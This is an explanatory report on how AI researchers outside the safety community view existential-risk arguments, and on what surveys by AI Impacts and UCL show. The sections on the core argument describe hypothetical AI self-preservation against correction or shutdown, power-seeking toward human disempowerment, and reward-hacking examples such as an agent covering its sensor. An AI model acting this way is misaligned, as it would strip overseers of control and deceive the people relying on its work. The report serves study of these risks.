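# What AI Researchers Outside the Safety Community Know and Think of AI Safety Arguments

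## The arguments, the two communities and how engagement is measured

Since the early 2000s, a growing group of researchers and writers has argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. They call this an existential risk. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for any very large harm. Experts disagree enormously about the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, informally called P(doom). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the extremes as 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning.

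Most people who publish or work in machine learning do not specialise in AI safety. When one of these mainstream researchers shows no concern, outsiders can't easily tell why. The researcher may have considered the safety arguments and rejected them, may never have encountered them, or may accept them but have other priorities.

### Two overlapping communities

The rationalist community formed around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in 2009. Its members try to reason more accurately, drawing heavily on probability theory and research into cognitive bias. The danger from superintelligent machines has long been one of their main interests. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, shares many members with the rationalists and became a major funder of work on AI risk. The AI safety community consists of researchers and writers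 who work mainly on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with both groups, but many of its members belong to neither.

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener had all raised the worry earlier, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. The newer writers added a detailed argument, which a few academics then brought closer to mainstream machine learning. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) highlights a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and another at Asilomar in January 2017, which led to principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. Between the two conferences, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' concerns into five technical problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that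 paper as the start of the field's technical agenda. One of the five is reward hacking, where a system finds a loophole that scores well without doing the job.

By 2021 the field still had no conference of its own, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), but NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the large AI conferences, regularly hosted safety workshops. A machine-learning researcher could therefore have attended the same conferences as safety researchers for years and known their work only as a list of engineering problems, with no mention of extinction.

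Relations between the two communities were cool. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals and interests people intend.) Interest has since surged. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field has also broadened to include technical governance and system safety, partly in response to critics who found it insular. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk, a concern once discussed mostly on the forums.

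The boundary of the AI safety field is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the obvious definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, clashes with how safety researchers and organisations themselves think and talk. A survey that sorts people into "safety researchers" and "others" therefore has to choose a definition. Safety researchers also disagree among themselves. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with safety experts, which showed more opposition than expected to the standard picture, in which the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI.

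### The core argument and the objection to each step

The argument exists in many versions. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one of the most explicit, with six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would do for those plans.
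2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways turn out to be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage of more than a trillion dollars.
5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless.
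6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of the six probabilities. A reader who gives every premise 80% ends at about 26%, while a reader who gives every premise 60% ends at about 5%, even though both think each step is more likely than not. Carlsmith's own total was roughly 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

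Four claims do most of the work, and each has a standard objection.

**Capable AI gets built.** The usual objection is that such systems are far off, or that no credible path leads to them. Carlsmith answers that the main argument doesn't depend on a particular date. A related objection disputes how fast AI would improve. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of the argument that includes an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself and each improvement makes the next one easier. Carlsmith puts much less weight on that idea, so someone who finds the explosion far-fetched has a reason to reject that version of the argument but has not answered his.

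**Its goals may differ from ours.** *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily be kinder. The goals can go wrong in two familiar ways. First, designers may reward a stand-in for what they want. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Second, the system may learn the wrong goal from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old place.

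Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts such cases but argues that they don't show misalignment on a catastrophic scale. A system that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe would require a system with almost no aversion to disempowering humanity, and the tomato and coin cases come nowhere near that. Thorstad adds that language models understand ordinary morality. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. But this only shows that the model can produce the right answer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) had already argued that an AI may know what people wanted and still not do it. The main question is whether the training that produces moral understanding also produces the motive to act on it.

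**Instrumental convergence gives an AI reasons to resist correction.** Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. An AI will not achieve its current goal if it no longer exists or if people have rewritten that goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes these tendencies as "drives" that appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless designers explicitly counteract them.

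The argument derives self-preservation from having a goal at all, so it isn't answered by the popular objection that people design machines, whereas evolution gave animals their urge to survive. Thorstad's stronger objection is that even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it, let alone as far as the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position, arguing that the power-seeking claim is partly true but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals one often cannot tell which of its options brings more power. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is the case that worries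 people most.

**People may be unable to switch it off.** In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and added that they would then turn the computers off. Others point out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until someone had automated the whole economy. The standard reply is that a machine smarter than any human would also think of the off switch and prepare for it. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish the chances to intervene before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, and find the later ones unpromising. Their reasoning depends on defining superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, so it is weaker when applied to a system that is merely very good at many things.

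### Five meanings of engagement

A researcher can engage with this argument in five ways. She may have heard it, and she may be able to restate it in a form its proponents would recognise. She may be able to answer it, which means giving a reason why some step fails and responding to the usual reply. She may accept it, wholly or with some probability, and she may have changed her work because of it.

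Ingrid, an invented researcher, trains speech-recognition models at a university. She heard the argument at a conference workshop in 2018, read Bostrom's book afterwards and can explain all four claims. She answers that models trained on human speech and writing pick up human norms, so their goals will not stray far. Nobody has put to her the reply that a model can know a norm without acting on it, so her answer is only partly tested at best. She puts P(doom) at 2%. Three years ago she moved part of her group onto detecting words that the models invent, because safety funders like the topic and the money was easier to get.

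Ingrid scores high on hearing and restating the argument, middling on answering it and low on accepting it. Her work has changed, but not because of the argument. Someone who counted her recent papers might classify her as an AI safety researcher, even though her P(doom) would place her among the sceptics.

Survey questions easily blur these distinctions. Field asked people to rate their own familiarity with several concepts. The 63% who reported no familiarity with instrumental convergence include both people who had never heard of it and people who had only heard of it. A self-rating also doesn't show whether the person could restate the idea.

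Someone can also accept the argument and still think that misinformation, lost privacy and biased algorithms should take priority now. Some critics, among them the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, regard talk of extinction as a diversion from such harms. Swoboda and colleagues found this charge largely unsupported, since attention to present harms has held steady or grown. Both objections concern priorities, and neither is evidence against any of the four claims.

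### What to check in a survey

Field emailed 1,090 people. Most had published papers at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, who made up most of the safety researchers. The results therefore mainly describe academics who publish at one conference, and the overall percentages depend a little on how many fellows were emailed.

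Field received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. A low response rate does no harm if the people who reply resemble those who don't, but if they differ on the thing being studied, the resulting non-response bias can be large. For example, if exactly half of the 1,090 experts were worried about AI, and 15% of the worried replied but only 5% of the others, there would be about 82 worried replies and 27 unworried ones. The overall response rate would still be 10%, but three quarters of the respondents would be worried, compared with half of all the experts.

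The wording of a survey question can also change the answers, which is called a framing effect. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those answers can be consistent, since a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern, but someone writing a headline could choose either figure. Definitions can also affect answers. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, but Field defined it as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. A person could reasonably give different dates for the two.

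Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Learning the concepts may make people worry, worried people may read about the concepts, or something else, such as joining a safety fellowship, may cause both. A single round of questions cannot show which of these explains the correlation. Randomly assigning people to read different texts can help, because a later difference in their answers is probably due to the texts, or to chance if the groups are small.

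### Rival explanations for the disagreement

Many in the safety community find it natural to attribute mainstream researchers' scepticism to unfamiliarity with the argument. If they are right, mainstream researchers who learn the argument should become more concerned, and few who know it well should be sceptics.

If researchers have considered the arguments and disagree, there should be well-informed sceptics who can say which step they reject. People who argue in public provide some evidence of this. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on existential risk and looked for the points where they diverged. Claims about causes made up 40% of the underlying disagreements and forecasts another 26%, both well above their share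 of the premises. Present facts accounted for 19% and values for 11%, both below their share. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether failures would be recoverable. However, a podcast host chose these people, and most had thought about AI for years, so their arguments are poor evidence about a typical NeurIPS author who has never had to defend a position.

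The two communities may have differed in their views before their members gained any expertise, because people choose which community to join. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical path in which a computer science student joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. If worried students take that path and unworried ones go elsewhere, safety researchers' greater concern is little evidence of what their expertise taught them. Selection could also lower the level of concern among researchers outside the safety community, if people who think AI is dangerous decline to build it.

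Both communities also have a professional interest in their views on AI risk, which can explain why those views are comfortable but not whether they are true. Someone whose salary depends on building AI has a motive to think it safe. Safety organisations depend heavily on donors who are motivated by the risk. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, for example, has put more than $205 million into work on "transformative AI" since January 2024, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds.

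Finally, people may expect AGI at different times. A researcher who expects it around 2100 can accept all four claims and see no reason to change jobs, while a colleague who expects it within three years may leave their current work immediately. If timing is the main cause, concern should rise as people come to expect AGI sooner. Asking the same survey question over several years can reveal such a rise, but only asking the same people each time can rule out a change in who answered as the explanation.

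## The AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning authors

Most statements about how many AI researchers fear extinction go back to one series of surveys. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with 2016. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, two years after its newest answers were collected.

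### Sampling, payment and random wording

In 2016 and 2022, Grace's team invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML. The 2022 survey went to only a random half of them, because another survey had the other half of the addresses, and 738 people took part, a response rate of 17%. For 2023 the team added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people. Some 1,600 messages bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people replied, or 15%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace says that the 2016 rate was somewhat higher. In 2023, authors from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as those from the new venues, so adding venues probably had little effect on the comparison between years.

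Because the team worked from a list of publications instead of asking contacts to pass the survey around, they knew exactly whom they had invited and could later look up the people who didn't answer. But the list leaves out the many engineers at AI companies who never publish.

Before the main mailing in 2023, the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered $50, or a donation of the same size, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, and people who didn't respond got at least four reminders. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

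The software gave each respondent a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey short and let the team word the same question differently for different people. One such test concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's stand-in for AGI, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half were given fixed dates and estimated the probability by each one, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

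The team found an even larger gap when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the team could not explain the difference of about 70 years. This inconsistency also matters when interpreting the answers about risk.

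### Four ways of asking about extinction

Every respondent in 2023 was asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, assuming it will exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Nearly all of them were later asked one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, has the full figures.

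| What respondents put a probability on (2023) | Number who answered | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

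The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If six of ten researchers say 5%, three say 10% and one says 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15%. Neither number describes a typical researcher very well, since opinions are spread out. On the question with five outcomes, one person in ten gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25%, and about four in ten gave it less than 5%.

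The question about extinction caused by losing control of AI got higher estimates than the question about extinction caused by AI advances in general, both in 2023 and in 2022 (when the means were 20.5% and 15.7%). These results are inconsistent, because the first event is a case of the second and so cannot be more likely. No individual contradicted herself, since each person saw only one version of the question. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with samples of this size it would produce so large a gap in the 2023 means less than 1% of the time.

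There are two plausible explanations. People often find an outcome more likely when they hear how it could come about, and this question mentions loss of control. Or some respondents may have read it as asking how likely such systems are to destroy us if we can't control them, which is probably a higher number. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the answers changed less than that suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or more, and that share rose from 47% to 51%.

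The question with five outcomes got the lowest mean, though one might expect it to get the highest, because it assumes that the powerful AI exists and its worst category is at least as broad as the outcomes in the direct questions. The same people, on the same day, gave an average of 9% in this format and roughly 16% when asked directly. The format probably explains much of the difference, since a respondent who gives 40% to disaster has only 60% left for the other four outcomes, and seeing them listed may remind her how many there are.

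The 38% to 51% range that the paper highlights therefore comes from differences in question wording, and there is no particular reason to prefer one wording over the others. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Agreeing with the argument and ranking it

A probability of extinction doesn't show which parts of the safety argument a person accepts. Several other questions come closer to that.

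The team showed some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's 2014 concern that an advanced AI will do exactly what it is asked, even when people meant something else. In 2023, 41% called this a very important problem, and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. Although 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, respondents on the whole did not think it was more valuable to work on today.

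A small majority accepted one claim in the argument, that an AI's goals may differ from ours, but most of them did not conclude that they or their colleagues should drop other work to address it. They may also have agreed with Russell's point without believing anything about extinction, as an engineer might after watching a system find a loophole in its reward. Because respondents read the summary immediately before rating it, we can't tell from their ratings whether they had seen the argument before.

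Respondents were more doubtful about power-seeking, the step that turns a badly chosen goal into a threat to humanity. The team listed eleven traits and asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of them in 2043. 82% thought it likely or very likely that these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" came last and was the only trait with a median below an even chance. Many respondents apparently expect AI to surprise its makers but not to seek power, which is roughly the position Thorstad's objection supports.

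Respondents were similarly divided about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% for two years after AI had matched them and 60% for thirty years after.

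The team asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Harms that people can already observe came first. False information, such as deepfakes, was of "substantial" or "extreme" concern to 86%, and the manipulation of public opinion to 79%. Authoritarian control of populations and AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses each concerned 73% to that degree. Ranked by the share who chose "extreme", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose goals "were not set right" came seventh, and powerful AI with the wrong goals that reduces the human role in decisions came tenth. The question mixes how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so a low rank doesn't mean that respondents dismissed it.

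In 2023, 70% of respondents said that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does. The question defined this as AI research mainly meant to reduce risks rather than improve capabilities, and gave examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying existential risk. Half of the respondents saw an extra example about biased models, which made no detectable difference to the results. The 70% therefore includes people who want more work on discrimination or reliability and none on extinction.

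Of those asked, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research either "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". This fits awkwardly with the other answers, though respondents may have been thinking of the public, as Grace's team suggests. If so, a researcher can think both that 5% is a fair estimate and that most people who worry do so for bad reasons.

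### Which researchers were more worried

The surveys also roughly measured engagement by asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. "Very little" meant that they couldn't remember thinking about it, "a lot" that they had thought enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" that it was a particular interest. In 2023, 621 people chose one of the two lowest answers, and 1,113, about 40% of everyone who took part, chose one of the two highest. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

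If 40% of published authors have their own views on the subject, unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for mainstream scepticism. But respondents rated themselves, and someone can have views without ever having heard the standard replies to them. The team did not ask anyone to restate the argument or say where it fails.

Respondents who had thought more about the subject were somewhat more worried. On the direct extinction questions, those who had thought a lot or a great deal had a median answer of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues point out that this could be a selection effect, with worried people spending more time on the subject.

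Their appendix also reports a much larger difference, which cannot be right. In it, 71% of the thoughtful group put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. Yet the next table shows a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The figures also don't fit the total for the whole sample, in which 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave at least 10%. The two groups alone would account for around 1,000 of them, leaving fewer than 30 among the nearly 1,000 respondents in between.

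Two figures in the table were most likely swapped. The table gives 41% as the share of those who had thought a lot who put more than 10% on an extremely *good* outcome. If that figure and the 71% are switched, the results are consistent: 34% of those who had thought little were worried to this degree, 41% of those who had thought a lot, and about 37% of those in the middle. The difference would then be seven percentage points, not thirty-seven. The 71% is therefore probably an error, though it may be cited as proof that thinking about AI risk makes researchers fear it.

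Authors in industry and in academia both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions, though those in industry gave slightly more weight to extremely good outcomes. If people who build commercial AI for a living talked themselves out of worrying, one would expect a lower figure from industry. This is only a weak test, because academics also have careers and grants that depend on AI progress, and because industry authors were less likely to answer.

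Seniority had a small effect at most. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 59% of those with more than 1,000 citations and 48% of those who had worked in their field for twenty years or more. The median probability of extinction was higher, at 10%, among respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

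### Timelines and concern since 2016

The series allows a rough test of whether expected timing drives concern, in which case concern should rise as forecasts shorten.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060, but the share of respondents who wanted more priority for safety research rose from 49% to 68%. Respondents also came to rate Russell's problem as more important, more urgent and harder. By 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the forecast had moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, while the share who wanted more priority for safety research rose only from 68% to 70%. The mean probability respondents gave to extinction from AI advances went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for an extremely bad outcome on the five-way question fell from 14% to 9%.

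Concern rose while timelines stayed the same, and it did not change, or fell, when timelines shortened. This counts against timing as the main cause of changes in concern, but not decisively. The priority question went to only 167 people in 2016 and 263 in 2022, and different people answered each time. A year may also be too short for a new forecast to change people's priorities. Someone's estimate of whether AI will ever cause extinction needn't depend on when they expect AI to arrive, even if their choice of research topic does.

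### The dispute over the method

In January 2024, headlines reduced the results to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. Grace answered this and other criticism in October 2025, more convincingly on some points than on others.

Two large funders of AI safety, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the work. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to the respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that someone slanted the results, but a weaker one to the worry that people who already care about extinction choose the questions. The better defence against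 that worry is that the team registered its 2023 analysis in advance and published all the questions and the anonymised data, so sceptics can check them.

Only 655 people answered the question about the next 100 years because the software sent the others to a different version, not because they skipped it, as some critics concluded. In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% in the worst case, where everyone who left or skipped was among the least concerned. This defence is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished. But the extinction medians were the same in both years, which suggests that the people who dropped out in 2022 didn't affect the results much.

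The hardest question is who replied, because 85% of those invited in 2023 did not. Grace's first answer is that most of them couldn't have known the survey asked about risk. The invitation did not mention it, and nor does the welcome page in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which describes "a study of progress in artificial intelligence". In 2022 she varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, including Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, and saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she doesn't present this as a careful experiment. The invitations also linked to earlier rounds, so a curious or suspicious recipient could have found out more.

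The team then used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no clear link with views on AI, so correcting for them would change the results little. But the team could not look up whether non-respondents worried about AI, so the comparison could not test whether such worry affected who replied.

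The claim that "most AI researchers see at least a 5% risk" is fragile, because a fairly modest difference in willingness to reply could turn an even split into an apparent majority. Suppose that exactly half of the invited authors would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 17.4% of that half replied, and 12.6% of the other half, the overall response rate would be 15% and the first group would make up 58% of the sample, which is the share the team found.

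The claim that a large minority sees at least a 10% risk is much better supported. If only 10% of the population held that view, 57% of those who held it would have had to reply, compared with 10% of the others, to produce the 38% found in the sample. An email that never mentions risk is unlikely to produce such a gap. Even if every non-respondent were unconcerned, the roughly 1,030 published authors who gave at least 10% would be enough to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously.

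Grace's best evidence on this point is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, and so had little reason to take the survey because of it, also gave a median of 5% for extinction. Activists therefore can't be the source of that number. She accepts that safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but people with a special interest in the matter could make up at most 10.3% of the sample. Some people also refuse on principle. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain themselves, and two of the twelve who did mentioned consequences of such research that they wanted to prevent, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to draw conclusions from.

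A different team put the five-outcome question to NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019. About 20% replied, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues, whose own three survey rounds all gave 5%. The difference is small, but it shows that the result can vary between surveys.

A respondent who considers an event wildly improbable may write "5%" simply because it looks like a small number. In a study by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X".

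Grace finds it hard to believe that anything similar happened in her surveys. She argues that a person who means 0.0001% would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or more, and these can't all be attempts to express a tiny number. People who have thought a lot about AI risk have presumably come across other rare dangers by now, yet they give slightly higher figures, not radically lower ones.

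The argument works against the idea that people merely rounded up, but less well against the possibility that many respondents had no number in mind until they were asked for one, in which case the question format helps create the answer. Grace's results on tasks and occupations show that this can happen to experts. She considers the forecasts rough estimates, useful mainly because people had so often assumed that AI researchers weren't worried, and because policy depends on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

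Grace concedes that the results don't show how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. The direct questions include disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in other disasters. So even if every other criticism fails, "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" overstates what respondents said.

### The 2024 round and a new survey in 2026

The results of the 2024 round would show whether views have moved since. AlexChalk (2025) asked for more recent data in an effective altruism forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". Three months later, the AI Impacts FAQ still listed them as coming. Searches have not found them.

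In a November 2026 news report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) writes that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Searches found only this report, not the survey itself, so the survey's authors, sample and exact wording remain unconfirmed.

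Without them, it is risky to read the result as a change of mind. The nearest earlier figure is from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace (including 5% who chose "much slower"), 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. A move from 35% to more than half would be large, but the 2023 question concerned all AI progress and did not offer stopping as an option. A researcher who is happy for AI in general to speed up might still want the few companies at the frontier to slow down.

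## The University College London survey and others that ask for no forecast

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave an outcome of that kind at least a 10% chance. Much of the gap arises because AI Impacts asked researchers specifically for a probability of extinction.

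### Whom the UCL team reached

The team compiled a list of AI researchers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal publishes them. They collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision and language. These papers had 165,226 authors, and the team emailed a random 99,516 of them. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The analysis covers 4,260 respondents.

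The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, but only 4.3% of the people invited ended up in the results. UCL offered respondents no payment, while AI Impacts paid its respondents and got replies from 15% in 2023.

UCL's list is also broader than a list of conference authors, since it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The survey was available only in English, and 8% of those who gave a country worked in China. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. It's hard to say how that would bias the results, because someone angry about biased algorithms has as much reason to answer as someone who fears extinction.

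### How the team sorted 3,718 answers

Of the respondents, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team first tried software that finds topics automatically, but it didn't help, so they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher divided a tenth of them into 65 categories, or codes. The team revised these to 51 and gave each answer up to three. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper reports no check of whether a second person would have chosen the same codes. This matters for a small category because 3.4% of the answers is only about 126 people.

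Malicious use came first, with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job losses (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, behind bias, privacy and the worry that the public misunderstands AI. But no single worry was common. There were so many codes that the average one applied to fewer than 3% of the answers.

The size of a category also depends on how finely the coders divide the subject. Five of the codes concern advanced AI that goes wrong, escapes control or leaves people without a role.

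| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

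The shares for these five codes add up to 12%, which is an upper bound on the share of answers that had at least one of them. If someone wrote that a misaligned superintelligence might wipe us out, the coders could have put the answer under three of the five codes, and the sum would count it three times. If every answer with any of these codes had three of them, the five together would cover only 4% of the answers.

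The real overlap is probably much smaller than that. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of four codes for how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use). The separate shares of those codes add up to 26.8%, so few answers had more than one. If the five codes in the table overlap to the same degree, they cover about 11% of the answers.

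Some of that 11% weren't worried about anything like extinction. One respondent under "alignment and control" was worried about people using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests. So about 3% is a reasonable figure for extinction itself, and roughly a tenth of respondents were most worried about something close to the safety argument. The paper pools the codes about the use of AI but not the codes about advanced AI, which makes the difference between the two groups look larger than it is.

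### Why a person can fear extinction and name something else

When the same respondents chose harms from a list, 77% picked misinformation, according to Tech Brew (2025), but only about a ninth as many (8.8%) named it as their main worry in the empty box. If the ratio were the same for extinction, the 3.4% who wrote it in the box would correspond to about 30% who would have picked it from a list. The ratio may be different, but the example shows why 3.4% can't be treated as the share of researchers who take extinction seriously.

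People's main worry is often not the worst thing they think could happen. A commuter may accept that she has some chance of dying on the road and still say her mortgage worries her most. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance thinks it probably won't happen. She may expect it to be decades away if it does, and see nothing she could do about it. She may worry more about misinformation because she sees it on her phone every morning.

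An effective altruist might reply that worry should depend on probability multiplied by harm. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, far more than misinformation is likely to cause. By that standard, anyone who believes her own estimate of 5% should write "extinction" in the box. If few people who would give that estimate write it, they may not weigh harms this way, or they may not trust the number very much. Either way, a probability given in a survey is a poor guide to how a researcher will spend her time.

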